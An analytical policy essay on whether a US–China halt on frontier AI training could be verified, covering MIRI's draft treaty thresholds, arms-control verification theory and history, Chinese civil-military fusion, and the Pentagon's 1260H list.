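# Verifying a US–China Halt in AI Development: Sovereignty, Secrecy and Inspection

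## What would a halt require each country to prove?

A US–China halt in AI development would be an agreement to stop training AI systems more capable than a set limit, while existing systems stay in use. No such agreement exists, and the two governments are not negotiating one. If they signed one, each would suspect the other of continuing in secret and want to inspect its computing facilities, but neither wants its own inspected. The same buildings, and sometimes the same machines, may serve companies with trade secrets, intelligence agencies and armed forces. An inspector who can tell that a computer is not training a forbidden model can probably learn a good deal else about it.

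Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement. Enforcement, the response to a detected violation, is a separate matter. How hard verification would be depends on what each country has to show, which depends on how people build AI systems.

### Why verification starts with computers

A modern AI model consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training runs huge quantities of data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its output. Developers usually start with pre-training on a broad range of data, then use post-training to refine the model for particular uses. Running a finished model is called inference, and it uses the weights to answer a question or do a task without changing them.

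A halt would restrict training AI models but mostly allow running them. Both use AI chips, processors built mainly for this work, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. An inspector looking at a hall full of these chips would struggle to tell whether they were serving customers or training a successor model.

Training runs are usually measured by their total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform from start to finish. A single H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in the common 16-bit number format, and an "H100-equivalent" is any computing capacity that matches one H100.

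Operations are a proxy for capability, which is what people actually worry about. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rather limit capability directly, but they say nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Computing power can be counted. Training near the frontier takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors at their core. The largest data centers also draw so much power that they are hard to hide. Model weights, which fit on a disk, and ideas are easier to hide, so proposals for verification tend to begin with the chips.

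### A worked example: the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation which holds that building superintelligence (AI far better than people at every cognitive task) with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Their text is a full draft treaty in fifteen articles, and its strictness reflects that belief. They concede that the political will for it does not exist, and they describe their numbers as best guesses. The draft is still a useful reference case because it gives a figure or a procedure for almost every obligation.

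| What the draft limits | Threshold | Rule above the threshold | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | about 2 years |
| Post-training, including any further training of a model older than the agreement | 10^23 FLOP | Ban | about 73 days |
| Any training | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | about 7 days |
| Size of a chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Declared sites only | – |

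The last column is simple division. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so 10^22 operations take them some 630,000 seconds, a little over a week, and 10^24 take a hundred times as long. (Real chips run well below their peak, and half is a good result. But they can also work in a coarser 8-bit format at twice the speed, and the two roughly cancel.)

This arithmetic explains the figure of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and which MIRI's *Summary* compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Their owner could reach the monitored band in a week without telling anybody, but would need two years for a banned run. Someone who hid a hundred times as many, 1,600 H100-equivalents worth perhaps $50 million at the same price, could complete the banned run in a week. The scheme therefore depends on nobody keeping such a stock outside the declared sites,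 which are the facilities that a party has listed as holding AI chips and has opened to monitoring.

The ceiling is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI cites an estimate that about thirty models had passed 10^25 by 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a figure below current practice because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. They added the separate limit on post-training because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. No treaty can stop people from running those models, but it might limit how much people can improve them.

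An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It would decide by consensus, and either member could veto decisions by the council's technical agency, the Coalition Technical Body.

Under the rule for medium-sized training runs, those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP before starting. Inspectors from both countries, present at the facility, must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building, but a Chinese official inside an American company's data center would still have the power to stop its work, as would an American official in China.

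### The four claims

The draft's obligations come down to four claims that each party would have to make credible to the other:

- It has declared every cluster of AI chips above the size limit.
- It tracks every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site.
- Its declared chips do only permitted work.
- It has stopped restricted research.

Under the draft, each party has 120 days to find its clusters, gather them into declared sites and hand over a register of locations, quantities, chip types and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors can check the listed chips by visiting the sites and counting them, which is routine work. But each party also claims that its register is complete, and visits to listed sites can't establish that. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they add short-notice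 challenge inspections and rely on both countries' intelligence services.

A complete register would be out of date within months if new chips could go unrecorded, so the draft extends monitoring to the production lines. A party must also give 14 days' notice before it moves chips, and a broken chip counts as working until someone has witnessed its destruction.

Each country would also have to show what its declared chips are doing. The draft allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, declarations of each job, and spot checks that rerun a declared job to see whether the result matches. If the technical body still can't tell what the chips are doing, they must be turned off and stay off. This puts the burden of proof on the owner, so a country that wants to keep a facility opaque would lose the use of it. To protect secrets, facilities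 sensitive for national security might get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. How much this would help depends on whether automated checks work, and Scher and colleagues think that chip-based ones robust against a capable state are probably years away.

### Why research is the hardest thing to verify

The draft restricts research into new training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research into better AI chips, new ways to fabricate them, and techniques for spreading a training run over many separate locations, which would make the run harder to find. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars is still allowed.

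Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They propose it anyway because of an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three every year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 81 in four years and 100 a few months later. A system that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would then take 10^22, which sixteen H100s can do in a week, in a building that nobody monitors. The limit would be meaningless even if the chip registers and cameras all worked perfectly. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the FLOP that the draft's ceiling allows, so if the trend held, an equally capable model could be trained under the ceiling about a year after the draft's publication in November 2025.

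Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A slow decline would give the parties time to lower their thresholds, but a jump inside a secret project might not.

Research would be harder to check than chips, which have serial numbers and give off heat. It consists of people thinking, writing code and running experiments, many of which would be too small for the draft to require a report. The draft therefore focuses on the researchers. It assumes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and it proposes interviews, whistleblower protection, intelligence work and for each country to have its own agency to enforce the rules. MIRI points to nuclear precedents, including the International Science and Technology Center,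 which gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

These are reasonable tools against a rogue laboratory, but against a government they seem to me much weaker than the chip measures. A state that runs a secret project also runs the agency that polices research, and it decides how safe whistleblowers are.

Inspectors would have one indirect way to detect forbidden research. Training runs in the monitored band may use only methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique in the code is evidence that somebody did forbidden research. This would catch careless violators, but a government that took the trouble to hide a research program would presumably also keep its discoveries out of the runs it shows to inspectors.

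AI systems that do research themselves would make this worse. The draft mainly controls training, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if an existing model could automate much of AI development, controls would also have to cover running models, with more invasive checks. A country using an old system as permitted could then be developing a forbidden new one through the same activity on the same chips.

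All this matters more the longer the halt lasts. At a threefold gain each year, a halt of a year or two might survive some cheating on research if the ceiling started low enough and there was no big jump. MIRI's draft contemplates a halt lasting decades, which would depend mostly on the research limits.

### Where the two governments stand

Official talks between Washington and Beijing have not reached any of these questions. The last AI dialogue under the Biden administration was in May 2024, and more than two years passed before the next one (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks. The first session followed in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue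 on AI* (2026).

At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in or by November. The news site ChinaTechNews quotes both official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference is that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text has "AI". Neither passage mentions a limit on training or any kind of inspection. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

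An incident channel is much less demanding for a government than verification, because the government decides what to report. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to share.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out American aims for the next round of talks in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and he warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had scheduled that round for November 27.

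Trump and Xi met on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state account carried by Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump said that both leaders thought safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" were a good thing. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, from the Czech outlet iDNES.cz.

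Bessent reported the most specific result, saying after the talks that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The promise is small compared with a halt, but it already poses the same verification problem, because only the country concerned can see whether a human made the decision.

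As of December 2026, neither government has committed to limiting AI development. At the APEC summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. At a press conference on November 20, he said the two countries might build safeguards together, but he also said "Whoever wins SI wins" and signalled that restrictions on chip exports to China would stay, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

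The pressure for a limit comes from elsewhere. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace development in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, urged Congress to pause advanced AI development. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the news agency AFP that an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times).

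## Why can an inspection that reassures one side endanger the other?

Rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat, is incomplete. A government that intended to comply could open its territory to inspectors until the other side was satisfied, and inspectors cost far less than an arms race. Yet even governments that are complying keep inspectors out.

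Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than they came to find out. Inspectors who confirm that a base has no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

### A floor and a ceiling

Their model has two states. One could build a weapon in secret, and the other watches and can respond by arming or attacking. In each period, an attempt to build the weapon costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher notices it with probability τ. An agreement saves both sides the cost of a race, and the watcher can offer at most that saving, S, as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if the watcher caught and punished it. Leaving aside the discounting of later periods, the first state complies if

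[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The more valuable the weapon, the higher τ has to be.

This sets a minimum level of transparency, but there is also a maximum. Openness improves the inspecting side's prospects in a conflict, and past some point that side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection regime will work. Coe and Vaynman report in an appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm.

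Iraq is a stark example. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 (though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended), but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding weapons programs and protecting Saddam, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. If a data center turned inspectors away during a halt, the other side would likewise struggle to tell whether it was hiding banned AI work or protecting other secrets.

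Sometimes an inspection would reveal a weakness. Britain opposed inspections of its forces in the early 1930s partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. A country with fewer working AI chips than its rival supposes might keep inspectors out for the same reason. The great powers did limit battleships between the wars without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could see them in the dockyard.

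The trade-off can also ease. In talks on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing how permitted missiles worked. The Soviet leadership decided that inspections would embarrass its military more than they would weaken it.

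Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a radiation detector that could tell the banned SS-20 missile from the outwardly identical SS-25. They argue that no comparable method can detect in advance whether an AI system will do harm. A halt would need a less ambitious method, one that measures how much training has taken place. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful about that narrower problem. He points out that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and he thinks preparation could make the secrecy problems of checking AI chips no larger than those nuclear negotiators have managed before. But that preparation includes developing secure, privacy-preserving inspection methods, which is most of the problem.

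### Where AI computing falls

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, have used two scales to study which technologies make the trade-off worse. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors will see.

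In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies these ideas to AI. He compares missile silos, which are easy to spot and hard to mistake for anything civilian, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter might produce beer, vaccines or biological agents in a plant full of unrelated trade secrets. He puts large AI computing clusters somewhere between the two.

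Data centres are close to biotechnology in how integrated they are, because civilian and military users may share them. How distinguishable they are depends on what the inspector wants to know, because the building is easy to recognise but the work its chips are doing is not.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join cyber weapons and drones among the technologies with the worst prospects for arms control, because inspectors would need access to an AI system's inner workings to tell whether it was military or civilian. That is a strong argument against a ban on military AI, but it applies less to a halt, which would forbid training above the limit whatever its purpose. Inspectors would have to tell training from ordinary use and large training runs from small ones, but they would not need to know who a model was for.

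Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the 1920s. The great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, so that no one had to tell military ones from civilian ones, but their economies would have had to do without trucks. A halt would also sacrifice large civilian benefits for a clearer line between what is allowed and what is banned, though its inspectors would still be working in buildings full of other people's secrets.

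### How doubt feeds on itself

Daley's own contribution is to explain what happens once the United States and China start bargaining over an agreement milder than a halt. Under this hypothetical agreement, both would declare their large training runs and submit them to monitoring but could continue them. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors may see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. In the other country, officials and legislators whose consent the agreement needs cite this doubt to demand stronger proof. Providing it requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

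Better AI could help inspectors infer secrets more quickly from the data they collect. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images, hiring records and power consumption. The inspected country also has to worry about what future systems might extract from data it hands over today. Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

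This argument is drawn from arms control history, and AI negotiations have not got far enough for anyone to observe the loop in them. The loop isn't inevitable, since Washington ended up asking for less access in the INF talks than it had at first.

Daley proposes a remedy called "filterability". The method of collection would separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else, so monitors would not receive the information irrelevant to compliance that they normally promise to ignore. The inspected country could check for itself what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. If the question was whether a training run stayed below the limit, the monitors might get a yes or no, and the host would get a complete record of what left the building. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, are one candidate for part of this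 system.

Coe and Vaynman note that both sides would have to trust a neutral inspectorate to report violations and to keep spies out of its ranks. The UN inspectorate in Iraq reportedly failed to keep spies out. Filterability requires less trust, but Daley calls it a conjecture that a system for monitoring AI computing could achieve it against a determined state, and he expects some information to leak whatever the design.

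### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why filtering could decide whether an agreement is possible. Suppose a halt is worth 10 to a state, an undetected violation by its rival would do it 40 worth of harm, and it thinks the rival will cheat with probability one half. Its expected loss from undetected cheating is then 0.5 × 40 × (1 − detection rate), or 20 × (1 − detection rate). The state also loses from what the rival's inspectors learn on its territory. It accepts the agreement only if the two losses total less than 10.

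| Monitoring | Detection rate | Loss from undetected cheating | Disclosure cost | Total | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.4 | 12 | 2 | 14 | No |
| Unrestricted inspection | 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 11 | No |
| Filtered inspection | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | Yes |

Filtered inspection misses twice as many violations as unrestricted inspection, but this state is still better off with it. Each additional tenth of violations detected benefits the state by 2, while the disclosure required to detect the last tenth harms it by 5.

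The result depends heavily on how likely a government thinks its rival is to cheat, so two officials who agree about every instrument could still disagree about the treaty. A government that put the chance of cheating at one quarter would accept even weak monitoring, which would total 8. A government that was certain its rival would cheat would reject all three arrangements, including filtered inspection, which would total 12.

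The example probably undervalues detection because it holds the chance of cheating constant, although the main purpose of monitoring is to lower it. It also ignores false alarms, which make an agreement harder to sustain because a country that complies may be punished anyway. Finally, it covers only one government, and the other must also get an acceptable result from the same calculation with its own numbers.

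The most serious omission is the possibility that a lead in AI would be decisive. If an undetected violation caused a loss of 60, filtered inspection would total 10 and fail. If the loss were 1,000, the state would have to detect more than 98 percent of violations even if inspections disclosed nothing.

Coe and Vaynman argue that states could agree to limit even a decisive weapon if monitoring were perfect and revealed nothing else, because each would learn of the other's cheating at once and could respond as fast as it would have without an agreement. But a country that had shut down its own training program would need time to restart it, and it might be further behind than if it had never stopped.

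Daley argues that a country that expects its lead to bring lasting dominance may not want a halt at all. For that country, the 10 at the start of the example might be zero or negative, and then no level of transparency would be enough.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. It asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three.

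The two sides had started much further apart. TIME's *world test ban chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections and the United States proposed twenty. Moscow withdrew its offer the next year, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". It accepted inspections again in December 1962, after a misunderstanding. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that there had been no interpreter, and that Soviet officials believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered to settle for two to four visits, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

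Science had some influence on how many inspections the United States sought. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean recalls telling his Soviet counterpart that better instruments would leave fewer unidentified earthquakes each year, and that the number of inspections should bear a reasonable scientific relationship to the number of those events. But Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how many inspections they needed. The Soviet figure was three in both 1960 and 1963, even though the instruments had improved. Khrushchev said that any more would amount to spying.

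In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap over the number of inspections reflected "two different lines of reasoning". Their letter, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), adds that the sides had not settled how to carry out the inspections either, so splitting the difference at five would not have produced a treaty. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the underlying disagreement was that Washington thought promises were empty without controls, while Moscow regarded controls without disarmament as espionage.

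In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of three inspections. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the parties then removed the need for inspections by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

Daley concludes from this and from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification that instruments alone can't establish whether verification is adequate. They can show how likely a violation is to escape notice, but politicians decide how much of that risk to accept. Some also exploit the uncertainty. A country could in theory muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the test ban assumed this would be easy and treated the possibility as reason enough to reject the ban, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught.

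Coe and Vaynman think this approach overstates the role of domestic politics. In their view, hawks can block agreements only because inspections endanger the inspected side, which therefore refuses the access that would satisfy the hawks. The 1963 record gives both accounts some support. Khrushchev said he objected to inspections because of spying, and if they had been harmless he could have accepted seven, or twenty. But Kennedy (1963) told him that inspections were essential partly because of concern in Congress, which seismographs could not have removed. A broader comparison also points towards politics. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden, scores treaties by how intensively they are verified. It finds that high-risk treaties generally score higher, but that political factors better explain exceptions such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which scores low.

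The nearest thing to an official American standard dates from the 1980s. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* reports that the negotiator Paul Nitze called verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added that it should also detect patterns of smaller violations. For a halt, someone would have to decide how large an undeclared training run is significant and how soon is "in time". The hidden cluster in the MIRI example would need only about a week for a banned run. An inspection a month later might prove the violation, but by then the violator could have copied the model.

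## Why does Washington fear a covert Chinese program?

Washington worries that China would hide a cluster in a building that looks like any other data center. People who expect such a covert program usually believe both that the Chinese government would sign a halt intending to break it and that China mixes civilian and military work so thoroughly that outsiders would not notice a violation. Verification can help with the second problem. It can't change the government's intentions, but it can make cheating riskier.

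### How civil-military fusion works

Civil-military fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, firms and facilities between civilian and military use. Under Mao, defence needs dominated economic planning. Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the Communist Party created a commission, chaired by Xi, to direct it. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, describes an economy in which the state uses formal and informal means to steer private as well as public capital towards its strategic goals.

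Three state bodies appear often in American accounts of the policy. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) oversees the central government's enterprises. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates technology companies. The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND) coordinates research on weapons, nuclear equipment and aviation and supervises some universities, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026).

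The state also offers companies money and status. In 2021, for instance, it recognized the drone maker DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center." Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* reports Pentagon evidence that this status brings cash subsidies of 5 to 15 million yuan and tax breaks on imported equipment.

Private Chinese companies also have a legal duty to cooperate with the authorities under the 2017 National Intelligence Law, according to *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a submission to the US Commerce Department by FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank. This isn't evidence that officials have ever told a company to train a model for the army, but a company that received such an order would probably find it hard to refuse or to tell a foreign inspector about it.

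FDD goes further and claims that fusion "will ensure the rapid weaponization of any private-sector innovation". I doubt the policy works so well, since a state that pays companies to take part presumably can't count on all of them to do it unasked. Asia Times notes that China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 doesn't mention fusion by name, though it does call for stronger "integrated national strategies", which sounds much the same. Beijing may have changed the policy or only dropped a phrase that annoyed Washington.

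That ambiguity has already changed American policy. From the 1990s the United States approved many exports to civilian buyers in China but refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. Kot argues that this distinction became harder to maintain as Chinese companies, the state and the military grew closer. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted advanced computing exports to China as a whole, citing the Chinese military's use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Kot draws on a single case and wants readers to examine Washington's picture of China critically, but his account explains why American officials would give little weight to a Chinese assurance that a data center is civilian.

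### Where a banned project could hide

A halt would leave existing AI systems running, so Chinese companies would keep their AI chips and the engineers who know how to use them. If the leadership wanted a forbidden model, it could ask a cloud company to set aside part of a data center and record the work as ordinary customer service. The engineers could stay at their usual desks, and the army could collect the finished weights on a disk. A large cloud provider owns many times the 1,600 H100-equivalents in the MIRI example of a hidden cluster.

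A university would suit the research, which would look like ordinary computer science from outside. A military base would offer the most secrecy, and companies could lend it people and equipment. Military-civil fusion would make these arrangements less conspicuous, because exchanges of staff and money between companies, universities and the armed forces don't raise suspicion when they are routine.

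Hiding a project in a large company, however, risks exposure. Such companies have investors, foreign customers and thousands of employees, any of whom might talk, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York. A government that cared most about secrecy might well choose the base instead.

### What the Pentagon's list shows

The best-known American record of military-civil fusion is the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", called the 1260H list after a section of a 2021 defence law. Congress first asked for a similar list in 1998 and has widened the definition several times. Since December 2024, a company has qualified if it is "affiliated" with China's military, its security services or bodies such as SASAC and MIIT. The law defines "affiliated" as "in close formal or informal association".

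The list grew from 134 firms in 2025 (Takshashila Institution, *An Updated 1260H List*, 2026) to 188 in June 2026 (AP, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, 2026). The newcomers include Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's main AI developers, as well as makers of electric cars, solar panels and robots (WilmerHale, *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List*, 2026). The Pentagon is no longer allowed to buy from listed companies. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the new designations a warning to American businesses and all levels of government (quoted in FDD, *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program*, 2026).

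The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives a reason for each entry, usually in a sentence or two. For the companies that matter most to AI computing, the reasons are these:

| Company | Role in AI | Stated links | Does the entry cite the People's Liberation Army (PLA)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Cloud computing, Qwen models | SASAC, MIIT | No |
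| Baidu | AI models | SASAC, MIIT | No |
| SenseTime | AI software | SASAC, MIIT | No |
| Huawei | Ascend AI chips | SASAC, MIIT | No |
| SMIC | Chip manufacturing | SASAC (indirect owner) | No |
| Tencent | Cloud computing, AI models | PLA | Yes |
| Sugon | Supercomputers | SASAC, MIIT, PLA | Yes |

None of these entries names a military AI project. Alibaba has sued. It argues in its petition that a regulator is not an affiliate, and it points out that every company operating in China, including American ones, has to comply with MIIT's rules.

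Alibaba faces more serious allegations than those in the notice. According to Asia Times, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 on a declassified White House memo alleging that the company had given the PLA customer data, AI services and details of unpatched software flaws. Alibaba denied this. The memo apparently drew on top secret intelligence, so outsiders can't check its claims.

American judges have looked more closely at some of the other listings. The drug-services company WuXi AppTec is not an AI firm, but its case shows how little evidence a listing may rest on. The Pentagon's internal report gave three grounds:

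- A fund linked to a state-owned aircraft maker held 5.32 percent of WuXi's shares.
- WuXi had allegedly worked on five studies, or sets of studies, with universities that SASTIND supervises.
- One of its subsidiaries had carried out a single study with the PLA's General Hospital.

In August 2026 the court suspended WuXi AppTec's designation. Although judges are extremely deferential to the government on national security, the court found all three grounds factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The Pentagon took WuXi off the list in November but reserved the right to put it back, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported (Zhang, 2026, *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*). Xiaomi and the chip-equipment maker AMEC had also come off the list after suing (Hindustan Times, *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon’s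 blacklist*). In October, Alibaba won a ruling against a related lobbying ban, but the judge did not decide whether the company belongs on the list (Bloomberg, *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting*).

In DJI's case, by contrast, the Pentagon claims that the company contributes to China's defence industry but blacked out everything under that heading in the public version of its report. According to Tom's Hardware, an appeals court ruled in August 2026 that a lower court should not have accepted the claim without reading the classified evidence. DJI stays on the list while a judge reads that evidence. It may be strong, but Washington might face the same difficulty during a halt whenever it accused China of cheating, because proving the charge could mean revealing how it knew.

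The list would be a poor guide to a covert program even if every entry were justified. It covers only commercial companies that operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, so it leaves out military laboratories and start-ups that do business only in China. In June the Pentagon removed ten entities because they did not operate in the United States, a reason unrelated to whom they work for in China.

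FDD (2025) cites reports that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models for non-combat duties. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the army could do this without the company's help. Like the list, these reports concern Chinese military ties to commercial technology and are not evidence of hidden training. There is also no limit yet for China to have broken.

### Would Beijing sign and cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject any such agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank that published the article in July, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies. They accept that finding some way to control the spread of the most advanced AI is "incredibly important", but they want the United States to do it alone, by denying China chips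 and the tools to make them.

Some who fear a covert Chinese program argue that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They write that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses state power to avoid the obligations, much as Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union broke arms agreements. They also cite a 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to the AI company Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude model against about thirty targets.

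This argument relies on character and analogy. The espionage shows that Beijing will use American AI against American interests, but spying on a rival is different from breaking a treaty with it. The Versailles example supports a different conclusion because, by Dodge and Hochberg's own account, the other powers knew about Germany's violations and did nothing. Better inspections would not have helped, because those powers lacked the will to enforce the treaty.

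Bad faith alone doesn't make verification useless either. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the risk of getting caught can restrain even a government that cares nothing for its promises. And in the earlier example with invented numbers, the state that was certain its rival would cheat would accept filtered inspection after all if it caught more than 85 percent of violations, instead of 80, and revealed no more. (This assumes that the halt is still worth 10 to it, which is generous if the other side is bound to break it.)

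If Beijing would cheat whatever the risk, Dodge and Hochberg are right and Washington should not sign. But if it would cheat only when it expected to get away with it, the problem is the mixed facilities, and inspectors can work on that. I know of no public evidence that establishes which is true.

Dodge and Hochberg add that China is behind in AI models and hardware, and would therefore gain by slowing everyone else down. That works if China continues development in secret. If both sides complied, a halt would leave the United States with better models and chips, so China would have little reason to want one, though it might if it feared falling further behind. The advantage they describe comes mostly from undetected cheating, so it shrinks as detection improves.

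### Can anyone count AI?

Another part of their case doesn't depend on Chinese intentions at all. Arms control, they argue, works by counting weapons and capping their number, and AI is a general-purpose technology that doesn't fit the method. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". What matters is chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and they think that inspectors can't measure or limit any of these. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude largely wrote this section of the article, and that its ideas came out of a conversation with the model. The argument can be judged on its merits, but it is not the fruit of long experience in arms control.)

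This objection, like Vaynman and Volpe's doubts about AI arms control, seems right to me when applied to a ban on military uses. It is weaker against a halt, because people can count the chips that large training runs need. It is stronger when it concerns model weights and engineers, which a halt would struggle to control.

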